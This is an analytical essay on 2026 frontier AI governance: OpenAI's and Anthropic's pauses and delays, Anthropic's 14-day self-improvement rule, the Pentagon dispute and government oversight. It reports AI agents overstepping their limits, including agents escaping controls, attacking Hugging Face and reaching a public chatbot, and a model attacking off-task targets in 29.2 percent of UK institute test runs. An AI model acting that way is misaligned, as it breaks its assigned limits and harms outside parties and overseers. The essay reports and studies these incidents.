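In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, cites the pause as a choice that hurt the company's competitive position. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, so OpenAI knew that its controls had failed more than once. In one incident, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

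On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports. In heeding them, OpenAI gave up the income from a new flagship product, at least for a time. This is one of the year's best examples of a company restraining itself, since it acted before customers had the model. But OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders two months earlier, so we can't tell how much weight the researchers' warnings would have carried in a year without such attacks.

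OpenAI's leaders already seemed divided between speed and caution. Earlier in September the company explained how AI was accelerating its research, while its chief scientist described the growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

### Anthropic weakens a promise, then delays a model

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No government had asked for the change. The company made it because it decided it could not keep the promise regardless of what its rivals did.

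Yet Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. So Anthropic withdrew a general promise at about the time it became more cautious about one model. The two decisions are consistent if the company wanted to be careful but also to keep the choice for itself. But a promise is more useful to the public than a good decision, because people can hold a company to a promise.

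On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a second, more unusual delay and proposed new laws. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

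Anthropic has used some of the delay for work that outsiders would want it to do. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

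According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over a Chinese one. The research organisation METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

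Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that a stock index added Anthropic that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewarded caution. But it also gives no sign that investors thought the delay would be expensive.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will be able to confirm when training begins. The company had told prospective investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the schedule changed. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay affected future products more than the ones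 it was selling.

### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also adopted a rule against using each new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days, except in safety and security work. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which could cause an intelligence explosion. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

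A waiting period before each AI model could help build the next could limit how fast development accelerates. As an invented example, suppose a model takes 180 days to build and each model helps build the next in half the time, so the second takes 90 days and the third 45. The total is 180 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), which never exceeds 360 days, so in theory the company could build an unlimited number of models within a year. If each model had to wait *w* days before helping with the next, the company could advance by no more than 365/*w* steps a year, however fast the work became. That is 26 steps with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90.

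A 14-day wait would therefore stop a runaway process from finishing overnight but still allow a great deal of change in a year. People would have two weeks to study each model before it started work on the next. The rule also depends on how the company distinguishes safety research from capabilities research, and the same experiment can often serve both.

### Requests for rules that bind everyone

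Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei said some coordination between companies would need government support because it raises legal difficulties. Competition law is an obvious one, since an agreement between rivals to delay their products closely resembles a cartel.

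Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither response endorsed the whole plan. Evaluators have also received less access than promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let them in but, to protect trade secrets, have not let them see everything an employee could. Even so, METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research is the kind of information a regulator would want and might not have known to request.

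The November essay asks Congress for risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Under the proposal, states could still pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But he thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

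OpenAI's essay appeared a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. A company would also have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed each new threshold of ability. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

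One of those details is how to measure ability. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and lower is better. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models each give the same phrase a probability of 1/16. The model that treats the phrase as one piece has a perplexity of 16, while the model that splits it into two has a perplexity of 4, the square root of 16, although it predicted the phrase no better. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

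OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) was bolder and suggested an international authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. It also said developers could be coordinated through a project that major governments set up and existing efforts could join, or through an agreed limit on how fast AI's abilities could grow each year. OpenAI was thus prepared to discuss a joint project three years before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in a framework for government oversight that OpenAI published this year. Several of the duties the framework lists can't work until other things are in place, and OpenAI doesn't say what those are.

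Google has said less about slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, but it credits only Altman with a matching commitment to admit evaluators. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei's plan doesn't forbid new releases, so these launches don't prove that Google ignored it, but they make it hard to see what Google has given up to support a slower pace.

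### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which it considered unsafe. Its contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, was at stake, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

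The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February, Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Every military contractor would have had to cut its commercial ties with Anthropic, so refusing could cost the company far more than one contract. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

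Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she permanently blocked the designation, upholding four of the company's five claims. She found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had misunderstood how its technology worked, a mistake the company could have corrected if given the chance to respond. She also saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as essential to national security one week and as a likely saboteur the next. When she ruled, Huamani expected the government to fight the decision, and a narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

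The Pentagon argued that private suppliers should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. This is a serious democratic argument, since a voter might well prefer elected leaders to make such decisions. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government would therefore have lost little by respecting Anthropic's limits, but it tried to punish the company anyway.

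The case is the clearest test so far of Bostrom's dual veto. Anthropic kept its veto because it could refuse to sign a contract and could go to court. But the veto did more to protect Anthropic's models than to protect the public, because the Pentagon could turn to a competitor.

### What governments did as overseers

In September, Trump rejected the call for a slower pace, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). By then he knew about the attack on Hugging Face and had heard the companies' own warnings. He thought caution would make the United States lose its lead over China.

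Two weeks later Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. MercoPress noted in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promises to hire auditors and set up safety teams would face no legal penalty. Amodei says the accord encourages industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. On 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The government gave up almost nothing under the accord, and the companies mostly agreed to do things that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised.

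Shortly before the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Officials had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay shows that a legislature can weaken a safety law when compliance looks expensive, but it is poor evidence about catastrophic risk because the postponed duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while the rules for the most capable models became enforceable on schedule.

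Britain chose to build expertise in testing AI before it had a law regulating it. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without the cybersecurity safeguards included in the public version. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The tests gave people outside the company a measure of how fast one danger was growing, which few governments could have produced. But the institute relies on companies' cooperation and has no power to keep a model off the market.

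### Whether companies were more careful than governments

On one reading of the year, the companies restrained themselves while governments urged them on. OpenAI shelved a model, Anthropic delayed one, and both interrupted profitable work. The Pentagon demanded fewer limits, and the president refused to slow down. Someone who fears a national AI project could reasonably say that the people who would run it had already shown they would push for fewer limits and refuse to slow down.

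That reading fits the Trump administration much better than it fits governments in general. A federal judge protected Anthropic's right to criticise the administration, Britain tested models it had not built, and European regulators questioned the companies about their incidents. The companies also created the dangers they then took precautions against. A developer that stops training because its agents keep escaping deserves some credit, but it also chose to train and test them with inadequate controls.

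More importantly, no government is known to run a frontier project, so all this evidence concerns governments as overseers and customers. A customer wants a product with as few restrictions as possible and may never see its faults. An owner would know about the faults and take the blame for an accident, which might make it more careful. But a ministry that owned the laboratory could also keep the danger secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at Hanford. The Pentagon dispute shows that this administration resented limits on its use of AI, but not whether officials would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra if the government had owned it.

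Companies and governments also faced different consequences for being cautious. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved a model, but gained a better reputation for safety. An American president who slowed the industry would get little credit for an accident that never happened, and his opponents could blame him for any Chinese success. This greater political risk may be why governments were less cautious, and a government project would not remove it.

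### Whether companies acted only after harm

A less flattering reading is that companies changed course only after something went wrong, and now want laws because they can't restrain themselves alone. The timing supports the first claim. OpenAI's pause and shelved release came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei cites that attack as one of two reasons he changed his mind.

However, the companies were asking for rules long before the summer of 2026. In June 2025, Amodei called for a federal transparency standard, warning that companies might lose the incentive to disclose their safety work as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). OpenAI asked for shared standards and public oversight that November (Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks*, 2025). In June 2026, a month before the attack, Amodei called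 for compulsory tests for several catastrophic risks (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the government should be able to block dangerous models. By then, Anthropic had also been holding Mythos back from general release for four months, which was costlier than asking for rules.

The second half of the reading has stronger support, because the companies say much the same themselves. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion but makes each of the five leading companies, itself included, $0.4 billion better off by reducing the risk of an industry-wide disaster. A company that pauses alone loses $0.6 billion. If all five pause, each gains $1 billion (5 × $0.4 billion − $1 billion).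 Every company could therefore sincerely want a law requiring all five to pause, yet keep training if there is no such law.

Critics suspect that large developers simply want to keep newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that these developers can afford many lawyers and would use complicated rules for this purpose. He also asks who would control the officials in charge of a kill switch, Freedom Bunker reports. The objection about newcomers applies somewhat to audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionately more. It applies less to a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, because the leading companies build those models and would have to wait.

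Acting alone, Anthropic waits 14 days, a period it may lengthen over time. Its chief executive, Amodei, thinks the law should require every developer to wait four to six times as long. The difference suggests how much competition holds his company back.
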